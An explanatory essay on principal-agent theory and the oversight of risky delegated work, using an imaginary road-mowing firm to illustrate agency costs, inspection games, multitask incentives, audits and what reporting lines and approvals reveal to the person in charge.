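# Overseeing risky work done by others: principals, delegated agents and the limits of reporting lines

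## Delegation, hidden action and reporting lines: the basic ideas

Delegation means handing work to another person, or to a piece of software, while staying answerable for how it turns out. The person or body that hands over the work is the principal, and the person or software that does it is the agent. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that nobody could expect company directors, who manage other people's money, to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Economists developed a theory of this problem in the early 1970s, when Stephen Ross and Barry Mitnick arrived at it largely independently, as Zhang and Papagiannidis recount in *Agency Theory* (2025). The theory starts from the difficulty that the principal is not present while the agent works, so she has to judge the work from its results and from what people tell her.

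An imaginary firm cuts the grass along country roads. The owner works in an office, and a manager plans the routes and supervises the crew. An operator drives a tractor with a flail mower, a spinning drum of blades that occasionally throws a stone hard enough to injure a passer-by. The owner requires him to stop the drum whenever anyone on foot or on a bicycle comes within fifty metres. She pays him by the day and he goes home when he has finished the route, so every stop makes him get home a little later, at no cost to her.

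The owner cannot see from her office whether the operator stops. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this kind of problem hidden action, meaning that the agent does something the principal cannot observe. Insurers had long called it moral hazard, and both names are in use. If the owner fits a camera and sees him stop at fifty metres every time, she still does not know that this week's stretch is loose gravel, that the guard on the drum has worn thin, and that he reckons a stone could carry eighty metres. This is hidden information, and as Arrow pointed out, a principal who faces it may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Hidden information can also concern the agent himself. If the operator's eyesight is failing, he probably knew it before the owner hired him, and she would have needed a reference or a trial week to find out.

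The owner hears about the mower from a manager, who hears about it mostly from the operator. This chain of superiors, which passes information up and instructions down, is the reporting line. The manager is the owner's agent and, in the economist's sense, the operator's principal. He also has hidden actions of his own, since the owner may not know whether he drove out on Thursday to watch the mowing or filled in the inspection sheet at his desk. Fama and Jensen (1983) offered a reason why organisations have someone in his position. They argued that where the people who make decisions do not bear the financial consequences, organisations separate approving and checking decisions from proposing and carrying them out. For example, if the operator suggests mowing past the school at half past three, somebody else has to agree, but this separation only helps if the checker finds out what the operator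 did.

Escalation is passing a matter to someone with more authority because it is serious. The worn guard may warrant escalation rather than waiting for the monthly summary. An independent channel is a route by which information reaches the principal without passing through the managers it concerns, such as a phone line to the owner's office with its number painted on the tractor. An automated monitor is software that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. On the mower, it might be a program that checks the camera's pictures and cuts power to the drum.

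### What delegation costs

Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result that delegation produced. Narrowing the gap takes money, so a full account has to include that spending as well as the loss that remains. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave such an account in *Theory of the Firm*. They described an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions, and they defined agency costs as the sum of three items. All three items also arise on the roadside.

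The principal spends $6,000 a year on monitoring, of which $5,000 pays for the manager's unannounced visits and $1,000 for writing and teaching the fifty-metre rule. The rule counts as monitoring because Jensen and Meckling used the term to cover budgets, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent.

Bonding costs are what an agent spends to guarantee that he will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. Here the operator, who wants to keep the job, spends $1,000 on a switch that stops the drum whenever he leaves his seat.

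The residual loss is the cost to the principal of the divergence that remains despite these measures. Even with the visits and the switch, the operator sometimes lets the drum run with a walker forty metres away. The chance of an injury in any year is 1 in 100, but it would be 1 in 1,000 if he always stopped the drum. An injury would cost the owner $400,000 in compensation and lost contracts, so her expected cost is $4,000 a year instead of $400, and the residual loss is $3,600 a year.

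Agency costs are therefore $6,000 + $1,000 + $3,600 = $10,600 a year. Jensen and Meckling thought it generally impossible to reduce this figure to zero. A sensible owner stops adding visits when the next one would cost more than it saves her. They noted in a footnote that such costs arise at every level of an organisation, and that the levels below the top are harder to analyse because obligations there vary more and are less often written down. Their own model covered only owners and top managers, but much of what goes wrong in risky work happens at lower levels.

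### Conflicting interests and unequal information

The operator's wish to get home is at most half of the trouble behind the $10,600. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, named two basic ingredients of an incentive problem, conflicting objectives and unevenly spread information, and one can be present without the other.

Suppose the operator's interests still conflict with the owner's because he wants to leave early, but she sees every stop he makes and knows everything he knows about the road. She can then write a contract that pays him for the day only if he stopped whenever he should have, so his wish to leave early does her no harm. Laffont and Martimort accepted this result for the idealised case in which a court can enforce the contract. If owner and operator both know what happened but no court could establish it, the contract fails for a different reason,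 which they called nonverifiability.

Suppose instead that the operator wants exactly what the owner wants, because his own children cycle on this road, but he still lacks information she has. The county has told her that a running club will use the lane on Tuesday evening. Nobody tells him, and at six o'clock he starts mowing on a blind bend. Nobody shirked, and a heavier fine would not have stopped him. Economists studied this case before they studied incentives. In the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, every member has the same goal but different information, and the problem is to coordinate them by managing who knows what.

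LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concluded from this that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Whether that is right depends on how a principal-agent problem is defined. Laffont and Martimort would say that when goals are shared, the incentive problem disappears and a coordination problem remains. The distinction makes no practical difference to the runner on the blind bend, since both accounts agree that agency loss can occur without a bad motive.

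An agent with good intentions may still not share the principal's goals. Jensen (1994), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory*, defined a perfect agent as someone who ignores his own preferences and decides only by another's, and he argued that altruism does not produce one. Even Mother Teresa, he argued, would not have devoted her energy to whatever ends an employer chose. A kind-hearted operator might mow the verge by the bus stop first so that children waiting there can see the traffic, but do it while they are standing there. Jensen added a second source of agency costs, failures of self-control, and his evidence included soldiers who neglect to dig foxholes or change wet socks. People who neglect their own safety in this way will also skip some precautions that protect strangers.

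Incompetence also belongs on the list. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumed honest, dutiful agents and reached, with one exception, essentially the same predictions as the standard theory. If he is right, an owner who sees the loss that theory predicts has learned little about her operator's character. That makes it hard for her to know whether the operator cut corners and should be penalized, or misunderstood the instructions and needs better ones.

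### The word "agent" in economics, law and computing

Economists use the word very broadly. Arrow called a careless driver the agent and the person he runs into the principal, and treated a polluter as the agent of society, though he admitted that this was an odd use of language. He wanted to describe situations in which one party acts and another, who cannot see the action, bears the result. In that sense, a cyclist passing the mower would be a principal. But she did not delegate the work and is not accountable for it, so it is clearer to call her an outsider.

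In law the word has a narrower meaning, centered on the power to change another person's legal position. The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law. Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency Law* (2025) derives a three-part test from it: both sides consent, the principal has the right to control the agent's actions, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. The test does not require pay. A volunteer who repairs bicycles by the shop's handbook is an agent, but a repairer who sets his own hours and ignores the handbook is not. An economist would count both as agents.

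An agent acting with authority binds the principal to contracts, and the limits of that authority depend on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. An assistant who is given five dollars for a coffee and charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account has probably exceeded them. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives a separate rule for injuries, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If the operator's carelessness sends a stone into the cyclist, the owner is liable even though she was in her office and did not know the drum was running.

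In computing, an agent does not have to act for a principal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, compared the legal definition with the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, where an agent is a program that operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over time, adapts to change and pursues goals. Kleinberger (2011) wrote in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl also opposed treating software as a human representative. They preferred to use agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. For example, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another can restrict what the requesting program does.

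The user of the software is still responsible for what it does. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable when its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

For the purposes of oversight, a software agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, with little or no human direction between steps. If a software agent replaces the tractor's operator, the legal relationship between owner and operator ends, but the economic one remains. The owner still delegates decisions, cannot watch all of them and is responsible for the stones. Which of the theory's results hold for an agent that isn't paid is a separate question.

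### Why a clean record proves little

A risky operation is delegated work with a small chance of serious harm, often to outsiders. Mowing a verge and running a chemical plant are both examples. Such work differs from other delegated work because the principal can learn little from the results.

In Arrow's standard case, the outcome depends partly on the agent's action and partly on chance. Without chance, the principal could work back from the outcome to the action. A sales manager can nearly do this, because sales come in every week and a lazy salesman soon stands out. The mower's owner can infer far less, because even a careless operator rarely has an accident. Suppose she has no idea whether her operator follows the rule, and so starts with a 50% probability that he does. A careful operator has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without an injury, and a careless one has a 90% chance.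 After ten clean years, going by accidents alone, she should put the probability that he is careful at about 52%. To reach 90%, she would need about 240 clean years. A firm with 240 mowers could collect that much evidence in one year, but only about whether its operators in general follow the rule, not about any one of them.

She would learn far more from an injury, which would raise her confidence that he had been careless from 50% to about 91%, but only after the cyclist was in hospital.

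The finished routes she sees every week look the same whether he stops or not. If she paid him by the kilometre, they would mislead her, because the operator who never stops would cover the most ground and appear to be the best in the firm.

Delay makes matters worse. If hydraulic oil drips from the tractor into a ditch and reaches somebody's well six years later, the operator may have left and the owner may have sold up. Zhang and Papagiannidis give the textbook advice that where outcomes are noisy or slow to arrive and the work itself is fairly observable, the principal should govern behaviour through procedures, supervision and audits rather than rely on rewards for results. The usual reason is fairness to the agent, who should not lose pay over bad luck. In risky work, the result may also arrive too late to reward or punish anybody.

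The owner's calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders that she does not pay for. Jensen and Meckling measured residual loss by what the principal loses. Suppose an injury does $1 million of damage. The owner pays her $400,000, and the cyclist, who has no contract with the firm and no place in its reporting line, bears the rest. Spending another $3,000 a year on visits would halve the chance of an injury, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. That would save the owner $2,000 a year, so she declines. Counting the cyclist's share, it would save $5,000, more than the visits cost. An owner who keeps her agency costs as low as possible will therefore watch a dangerous machine less than she should, even if she and the operator are both honest.

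So the owner has to learn about conduct directly, but most of what she has in her office is documents. Stated policy is what is done according to the organisation's rules and leaders, in this case that the drum stops at fifty metres. Operational knowledge is the understanding, held by the people or systems doing the work, of how it is actually done. Here, the operator knows that he stops for children and slows down for everyone else.

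## How monitoring detects and deters unsafe conduct

The owner of the mowing firm can check on her operator before, during or after mowing. If he has to submit each route for approval, the manager can see that Tuesday's route passes the school and move it to the holidays. Prior approval can stop a bad job before it starts, and it lets the manager take account of things the operator may not know, such as the running club's booking. But it covers only the plan, and an operator with a good plan can still leave the drum running. Approval also delays harmless work. If it takes a day and one route in fifty needs changing, the other forty-nine are held up unnecessarily, and a manager who has just approved those forty-nine will probably not read the next one closely.

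A manager who watches the work can see the operator's conduct and step in when something is wrong. Each hour of work he watches takes an hour of his time. A camera takes less of his time, but it only helps if somebody looks at the pictures. The operator may also recognise the manager's van and stop at fifty metres only while it is parked there. Watching the operator also doesn't reveal hidden information, such as how worn the guard is.

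An audit afterwards can be slower and more thorough. An auditor can measure the guard, compare the drum's running log with the route, and notice that the drum never stopped on a Friday afternoon all season. But she finds only what left a trace. The log may show that the drum was turning at 3:40 but not that a child was standing at the bus stop. Her own incentives also affect how hard she looks. An audit comes too late to prevent the injury it investigates, so its value for safety depends largely on whether the operator expected it and behaved differently. People or programs overseeing software agents have the same choice of timing. They can hold an action for approval, watch it as it happens, or review it later from logs.

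### What makes a signal worth having

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when adding imperfect information about an agent's conduct improves a contract that otherwise depends only on the result. He found, as Steven Shavell did independently, that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did that the result does not. This is now called the informativeness principle. The signal can be very noisy, so even casual supervision can make both sides better off, as long as the information costs nothing to collect and use.

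That last condition matters because Holmström's result does not establish how valuable a signal is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb later found that the gains from more precise information can fall towards zero as the agency problem weakens. For example, an owner may gain almost nothing from a sharper camera if the operator has little reason to cut corners.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, illustrates what the principle rules out with an example from insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in, regardless of the size of the loss. On the roadside, the operator controls whether the drum is turning when a walker is forty metres away, but whether a stone then hits her or lands in the hedge is luck. A near miss is therefore as good evidence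 of his conduct as an injury, and an owner who reacts only to injuries ignores most of her evidence.

Facts the agent does not control can also be informative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the example of a manager, whose pay should depend on how her firm's share price compares with those of similar firms, so that she gains nothing from a general boom. If every operator in the county had trouble with flying stones last week, the new gravel is a more likely cause than carelessness. But Holmström warned that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or encourage them to collude.

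A clean accident record is a weak signal by this standard, which is why ten years without an injury barely changed the owner's estimate of her operator. If his habits create a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm in each operation, 200 operations will pass without harm 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). If he also fails to stop for one walker in five, a manager who watches twenty encounters without being noticed has a 99% chance of seeing at least one violation. An owner who waited for an accident would need about 4,500 operations to have the same chance of seeing an injury.

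The owner can't replace other information with a severe punishment for accidents, because even a careful mower operator occasionally has one, and she can't recover $400,000 from a man who owns a car and a caravan. In the 1970s the economist James Mirrlees constructed a case in which something like this works. The agent receives a fixed wage unless the result is so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce it, and then the punishment is enormous. Holmström explained that in Mirrlees's case an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, but he also called the example extremely unrealistic.

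Holmström's 1979 paper contains two more practical ways to save on monitoring. One is to investigate only when the result is bad. Many organisations do this, but in risky work it means investigating hardly ever, and always after the harm is done. The other is to check at random, which works particularly well when each check is precise. If a check reveals exactly what the agent did and the principal can set the penalty as high as she likes, even a tiny probability of checking is enough to deter unsafe conduct. But this assumes that the principal will carry out the checks she promised.

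### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied what happens when the owner is free not to inspect. In the inspection game, the operator decides whether to violate a rule and the owner decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice. The operator gains *g* if he violates the rule undetected and loses *F* if he is caught. An inspection costs the owner *c*, and if it finds a violation, it averts a loss of *L*.

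Neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the owner inspected every job, the operator would always comply and she would be wasting money on inspections. If she then stopped inspecting, he would stop complying. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, she inspects with some probability and he complies with some probability, and neither can do better by changing.

Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

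*g*(1 − *q*) = *Fq*, so *q* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

Let *p* be the probability of a violation. The owner is indifferent about inspecting when the cost equals the loss she can expect to avert:

*c* = *pL*, so *p* = *c*/*L*.

Suppose that leaving the drum running saves the operator $1 worth of time on each job, a detected violation leaves him $9 worse off, an inspection costs the owner $2, and each inspection that finds a violation saves her $100. In equilibrium, she inspects 10% of jobs and he violates the rule on 2% of them. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same kind of equilibrium and notes that, oddly, each side's behaviour depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

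| Per 100 jobs | Inspections | Violations | Violations not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty rises from $9 to $19 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Inspection cost falls from $2 to $1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Inspector bears only $10 of the loss | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Each inspection has a 50% chance of finding a violation | 20 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Owner commits to inspecting slightly more than 10% of jobs | just over 10 | 0 | 0 |

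The larger penalty deters the operator only at first, when a 10% chance of losing $19 is not worth a dollar. The owner then finds nothing when she inspects, so she inspects less, until at an inspection rate of 5% the operator is again indifferent between complying and violating. Violations return to 2%, because that is the rate at which an inspection is just worth its cost to her, and that rate does not depend on the penalty. Tsebelis (1990) argued on these grounds that, under a wide range of conditions, heavier penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. With these figures, the heavier penalty also saves the owner no money, since her inspections and the losses from violations she misses still add up to $2 a job. People on the road are slightly worse off because she catches fewer violations.

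Violations fall when the inspector has more reason to inspect. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, described this as a strategic incentive effect, in which one side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Halving the cost of inspections halves the violation rate. But if the owner leaves inspections to the manager, and an accident would cost him only $10, he will not drive out until violations reach 20%. A firm with a good rule and a heavy fine can therefore still have a high violation rate, because the inspector loses little when something goes wrong.

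#### Imperfect detection

Inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a version of the game in which an inspection catches a violator only with probability *d*. In the mowing example, the inspection rate then becomes *g*/[*d*(*g* + *F*)] and the violation rate *c*/(*dL*). At *d* = 50%, both rates double. Each inspection deters the operator less, so the owner inspects more often. The operator also violates more often, because each inspection is worth less to the owner.

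Below *d* = 10%, the operator violates the rule every time, even if every job is inspected. If the manager has a 5% chance of noticing, for example, the operator's expected loss from a violation is 45 cents, less than his expected gain of 95 cents. A larger penalty does help here. If it rises to $39, the owner can deter him again by inspecting, and the equilibrium has inspections on half of all jobs and violations on 40%. Tsebelis's result therefore applies only where the penalty and the quality of inspection are already enough to deter someone who expects an inspection. A penalty too small to do that is worth raising, although violations would still occur on 40% of jobs in this example, and the owner would do better to find a more observant manager.

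#### Promising to inspect

The last row of the table changes the rules by letting the owner announce an inspection rate and stick to it. If the rate is slightly above 10%, the operator does best by always complying, and the owner pays about 20 cents a job instead of $2. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, called this leadership, because the inspector moves first by committing to a strategy. A heavier penalty now helps the owner because she can promise fewer inspections.

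The promise to inspect is hard to keep because, when it works, nobody finds a violation, and after two such seasons the visits look like an obvious place to save money. A fixed number of visits is also a weakness, because the operator can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends an older model of this situation, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits in advance, the inspectee obeys the law as long as inspections remain. But if the owner has paid for ten visits and the tenth takes place in August, the operator knows that nobody will inspect him in September. She would do better to decide by lot each morning whether to inspect, without a quota, and to have someone with no stake in the mowing budget draw the lots.

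People do not play the game exactly as the theory predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, noted that many field studies had failed to confirm that heavier punishment reduces crime, a result the game can explain. But when Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the game's prediction in the laboratory for *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, heavier punishment did deter. They attributed this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) also calls Tsebelis's conclusion misleading for tax evasion because the players' payoffs are not independent. The more reliable lesson from the equilibrium is that raising a fine gives the inspector a reason to relax, not that fines are useless. An owner who raises a fine should therefore check whether the visits are still taking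 place.

### Rewarding output at the expense of safety

The operator has more to decide than the single choice considered so far. He has to cut grass, look out for walkers, check the guard and keep the blades balanced, and the owner can easily measure only the grass cutting. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens to the other duties when she pays for the one she can measure.

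In Holmström and Milgrom's central case, the agent has a limited amount of attention and does not mind which task he spends it on. He will therefore divide his time between two tasks only if an extra hour on either earns him the same amount. If cutting grass earns a bonus and watching for walkers earns nothing, he spends all his attention on the grass. The owner cannot pay for watchfulness because she has no measure of it. She can make the two rates equal only by paying no bonus for either task, so she should pay a fixed wage. They showed that this holds even if the agent is indifferent to risk, provided the unmeasured task is essential to the value of the job.

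Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will work up to some limit without a bonus or other extra pay, and that within that limit they are willing to divide their time as the principal prefers. Without this assumption, the fixed wage would not buy any safety either.

Suppose the owner pays $6 a kilometre, the mower covers four kilometres an hour, and proper stops take half an hour a day. Stopping now costs the operator $12 a day in lost pay, and he still gets home late. The piece rate therefore raises *g* in the inspection game. If *g* doubles from $1 to $2 and the penalty stays at $9, the owner has to commit to inspecting 18% of jobs instead of 10%, so paying the piece rate also makes her monitoring more expensive.

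Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that factories using piece rates often also monitor quality carefully. Another of their remedies is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The owner could pay the operator partly by the kilometre and have a mechanic on a fixed wage look after the guards and blades. She can't do this with the stops, because only the person driving can make them. The conflict also disappears where one task makes the other easier. If balanced blades cut faster and throw fewer stones, paying for distance gives the operator a reason to keep them balanced.

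Some evidence from American fast-food chains fits the theory. Holmström and Milgrom cited research showing that franchisees kept at least 90% of additional sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so she has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. An employed manager has less reason to protect that value, so giving him strong sales incentives would be more dangerous.

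The evidence on accidents is more anecdotal. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström suggested that pressure for measurable results at BP's exploration arm was probably one of the causes of the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He observed that companies can monitor safety but have difficulty monitoring how strictly people follow the rules. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry very little risk, so people under pressure put off the repair. This is a plausible application of the theory, but the theory cannot be tested on a single disaster with many causes.

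### Police patrols and fire alarms

All the checks so far depend on the owner or her manager going to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls this "police-patrol" oversight. The paper is about the US Congress, which other scholars had accused of neglecting its duty to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

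McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred alarms to patrols and had not neglected oversight. Members of Congress who patrol for violations spend much of their time examining conduct that harms nobody, and they still miss violations outside their sample. An alarm leaves the searching to the people affected, who know how they have been harmed, and a politician who responds to a complaint can take credit for it. The phone number painted on the tractor is a fire alarm that costs the owner very little and works on every road where somebody can read it.

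However, it works badly for many of the dangers that concern her. A walker who passes the running drum at forty metres and gets home unhurt does not know that the limit is fifty or that she was in danger, so she will not call. The family drinking from the well cannot taste the oil, and if they fall ill they may never connect the illness with a tractor that passed six years earlier. Those who do suspect something may each have too little at stake to pursue it. An alarm works only if a victim can see the harm, trace it to its source and reach someone willing to act. Where the harm is a small probability of disaster, there may be no complaints until the disaster happens, so their absence is no more reassuring than a clean accident record.

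### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken compared government audits with oversight by villagers. He ran a field experiment in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with money from a national development programme. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction started that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Separately, Olken randomly chose villages where hundreds of households would receive invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. In some of these villages, households also received forms for anonymous comments.

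To measure the effect, Olken compared what each village said it had spent on its road with an independent estimate of what the road had cost, and counted the difference as missing. For these estimates, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to work out approximately how much material was in them, surveyors collected local prices, and villagers reported what workers had been paid.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. The invitations had little effect on average. They reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost, as one would expect if alarms depend on victims who can see the harm. A labourer knows when he hasn't been paid, but hardly anyone can see that a road has too little gravel under its surface.

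Even the certainty of an audit did not prevent most of the losses. Detection was imperfect because the auditors mainly found failures of procedure, which seldom prove theft, so an official could be sure of an audit without being sure of punishment. Some of the misconduct also changed form. In villages expecting an audit, project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the road. The experiment is strong evidence that announced audits change conduct, because villages were assigned to them at random. But it concerned theft from a single project, and the auditors could still examine the road after it was finished, whereas a walker leaves no physical sample to examine.

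### When monitoring costs goodwill

In each of these models, monitoring has a cost but can otherwise only improve the agent's conduct. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested whether it can make conduct worse. In their laboratory experiment, one participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or force him to give at least a small minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

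A purely selfish agent gives nothing when no minimum is imposed and only the minimum when one is, so a principal dealing with selfish agents should always impose it. Many agents were not selfish, and they gave less when the principal had forced the minimum on them. With the two lower minimums, principals who imposed the minimum earned less on average than those who did not, but this disadvantage disappeared when the minimum was 20 points. Agents said in questionnaires that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

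Later repetitions with several hundred other students also found that some agents gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from the minimum. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that the hidden costs disappeared when agents could see the control as legitimate, for example because it did not single out one person. This suggests that the owner should put cameras on every mower and explain why, not just on the tractor of the man she suspects.

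Falk and Kosfeld's principals also cared about the average number of points, so a generous agent could make up for a mean one. Safety on the road is slightly different, because an operator who stops at eighty metres does not make up for another who never stops. A rule that forces the dangerous operator to stop at fifty metres may be worth having, even if the careful one resents it and starts stopping at fifty too.

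## What a reporting line tells the person in charge

However often the owner inspects, she spends most of the season in her office and learns about the mowing from her manager. She would need a reporting line even if everyone in the firm were honest and careful. Suppose she now has ten mowers, and each operator runs into ten problems a day, such as a clogged drum, a parked car or a wasps' nest in the hedge. If she handled all hundred problems herself, at six minutes each, they would take her ten hours a day.

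### Passing up only the exceptions

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled how an organisation can save this kind of attention. Learning to solve a type of problem takes time, so teaching everybody to solve everything would be wasteful. But finding the person who already knows the answer also takes effort. A hierarchy deals with both difficulties. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists in harder or rarer ones. Specialists pass up what they can't solve, and each layer can be smaller than the one below because fewer problems reach it.

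In the mowing firm, the operators might solve 90 of the day's 100 problems and the manager nine of the other ten. If each problem takes six minutes, the manager spends an hour on the ten that reach him, and the owner spends six minutes on the one he can't solve. She therefore hears about only one problem in 100, and it is unusual because neither the operators nor the manager could solve it.

In a later survey, Garicano treated organisations more generally as responses to the cognitive costs of their members. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) concluded in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the few empirical studies done by then had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. But the research they surveyed covered topics such as wages, productivity and international trade, so it does not show whether dangerous exceptions reach the top.

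A worker asks for help only when he knows he needs it, and Garicano's model assumes that he always knows. A clogged drum makes the need obvious because the operator can't carry on until somebody clears it, but he can keep working with a worn guard without noticing it. An operator who wrongly believes that fifty metres is a safe distance on loose gravel won't ask either, and he finishes the route as usual. If the operators fail to recognise four of the day's ten exceptions, only six reach the manager. He spends 36 minutes on them instead of an hour, and he may conclude that his crew is getting better at the job.

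Recognising an exception takes less knowledge than solving it, so the owner can teach operators to spot exceptions without teaching them the solutions. She could paint a line on each guard and tell the operators to call the manager when the metal has worn down to it. The manager could also check a few of the problems that the operators thought they had solved. These checks would take some of the attention that the hierarchy saves, but without them he would learn only about the mistakes that operators already suspect.

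### What each kind of report is evidence of

Every Friday the manager adds up the operators' sheets and sends the owner the week's routine indicators: kilometres mown, fuel used, stops and injuries. These figures are good evidence of trends in what they measure. If stops per kilometre fall by half in a month, the owner should ask why. But the figures leave out everything that nobody counts, and totals can hide a dangerous operator. If nine operators each stop nine times a day and a tenth never stops, the average is 8.1 stops a day, which makes the whole crew look careful.

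An exception report comes from the person who ran into the problem, so it has the weakness just described. A limit-breach report avoids that weakness because a risk department or a computer can produce it whenever a measured figure crosses a limit set in advance. For example, the workshop's computer might notify the manager when a mower has run for more than 200 hours since its last guard check. The notice is evidence that the mower has passed the limit, but not of how dangerous it is, since new guards may be safe for 400 hours and old ones for only 100. Checking the guard stops the notices and makes people safer, but the manager can also stop them without making anyone safer, by raising the limit to 300 hours or by no longer counting the hours when the drum turns slowly.

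After an injury or a near miss, the operator or his supervisor writes an incident report. It can be very informative about that event, particularly if he writes it the same day. The number of reports is harder to interpret because it depends on people's willingness to write them as well as on the number of incidents. If a crew has twenty near misses and reports one in ten, the owner receives two reports. If the crew then becomes safer and more open, and reports half of its ten near misses, she receives five. Incident reports also leave out whatever nobody noticed or somebody preferred not to mention.

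A certification is a signed statement that something is true, for instance that all ten guards meet the standard. The signer is usually the manager, and his signature is evidence that he was willing to be held responsible for the statement. Where the law punishes false certifications, he has a stronger reason to check before he signs. But the signature doesn't show how he knows the statement is true. If he signed because each operator had signed a similar form, and the owner then signs because the manager did, the firm has three layers of signatures but at most one person has looked at each guard.

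The owner's briefing before a decision usually comes from the person who wants her to decide in his favour. When the manager asks to mow past the school in term time, she learns from his briefing what he proposes and which reasons he is prepared to defend. Everything in it may be true, but he may still have left out a plan she would have preferred, such as mowing there in the holidays, because it would make his August busier.

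### Approval without control

The owner's signature on a briefing may not show that she was in control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Top executives, for example, have formal authority over a company's divisions but often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions propose. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, she will usually do better to accept his proposal than to pick an alternative she knows nothing about.

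Suppose the owner has to choose a mowing plan each week. Finding out what the possible plans are worth takes effort, and she succeeds with probability *E* and the manager with probability *e*. When she is informed, she picks the plan that is best for her, which is worth *B*. When only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* measures how closely their interests coincide. When neither is informed, nobody mows, because a plan picked blindly could be very bad. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her expected payoff is

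*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. Let *B* be $1,000 and *α* be 0.7, and suppose that the manager is informed 90% of the time and the owner 20%. Before the cost of her investigation, she can expect $200 from the weeks when she is informed and $504 from those when she relies on him, or $704 a week in total.

To see how much evidence her approvals provide, suppose the manager proposes a plan in each of 100 weeks and she cannot verify what he tells her about it. In 70 of those weeks, his favourite plan is also hers. In the other 30, his favourite has no value to her.

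| Owner's knowledge | Proposals | Approved | Approved but worth nothing to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Uninformed | 80 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 24 |

She knew nothing about 80 of the 94 plans she approved, and if she had been informed every week she would have refused 30 of the hundred. The minutes would record 94 approvals and six refusals, so a reader might conclude that she examines every plan and usually agrees. An auditor who wants to know whether she controls the mowing should therefore ask what she had found out before she signed.

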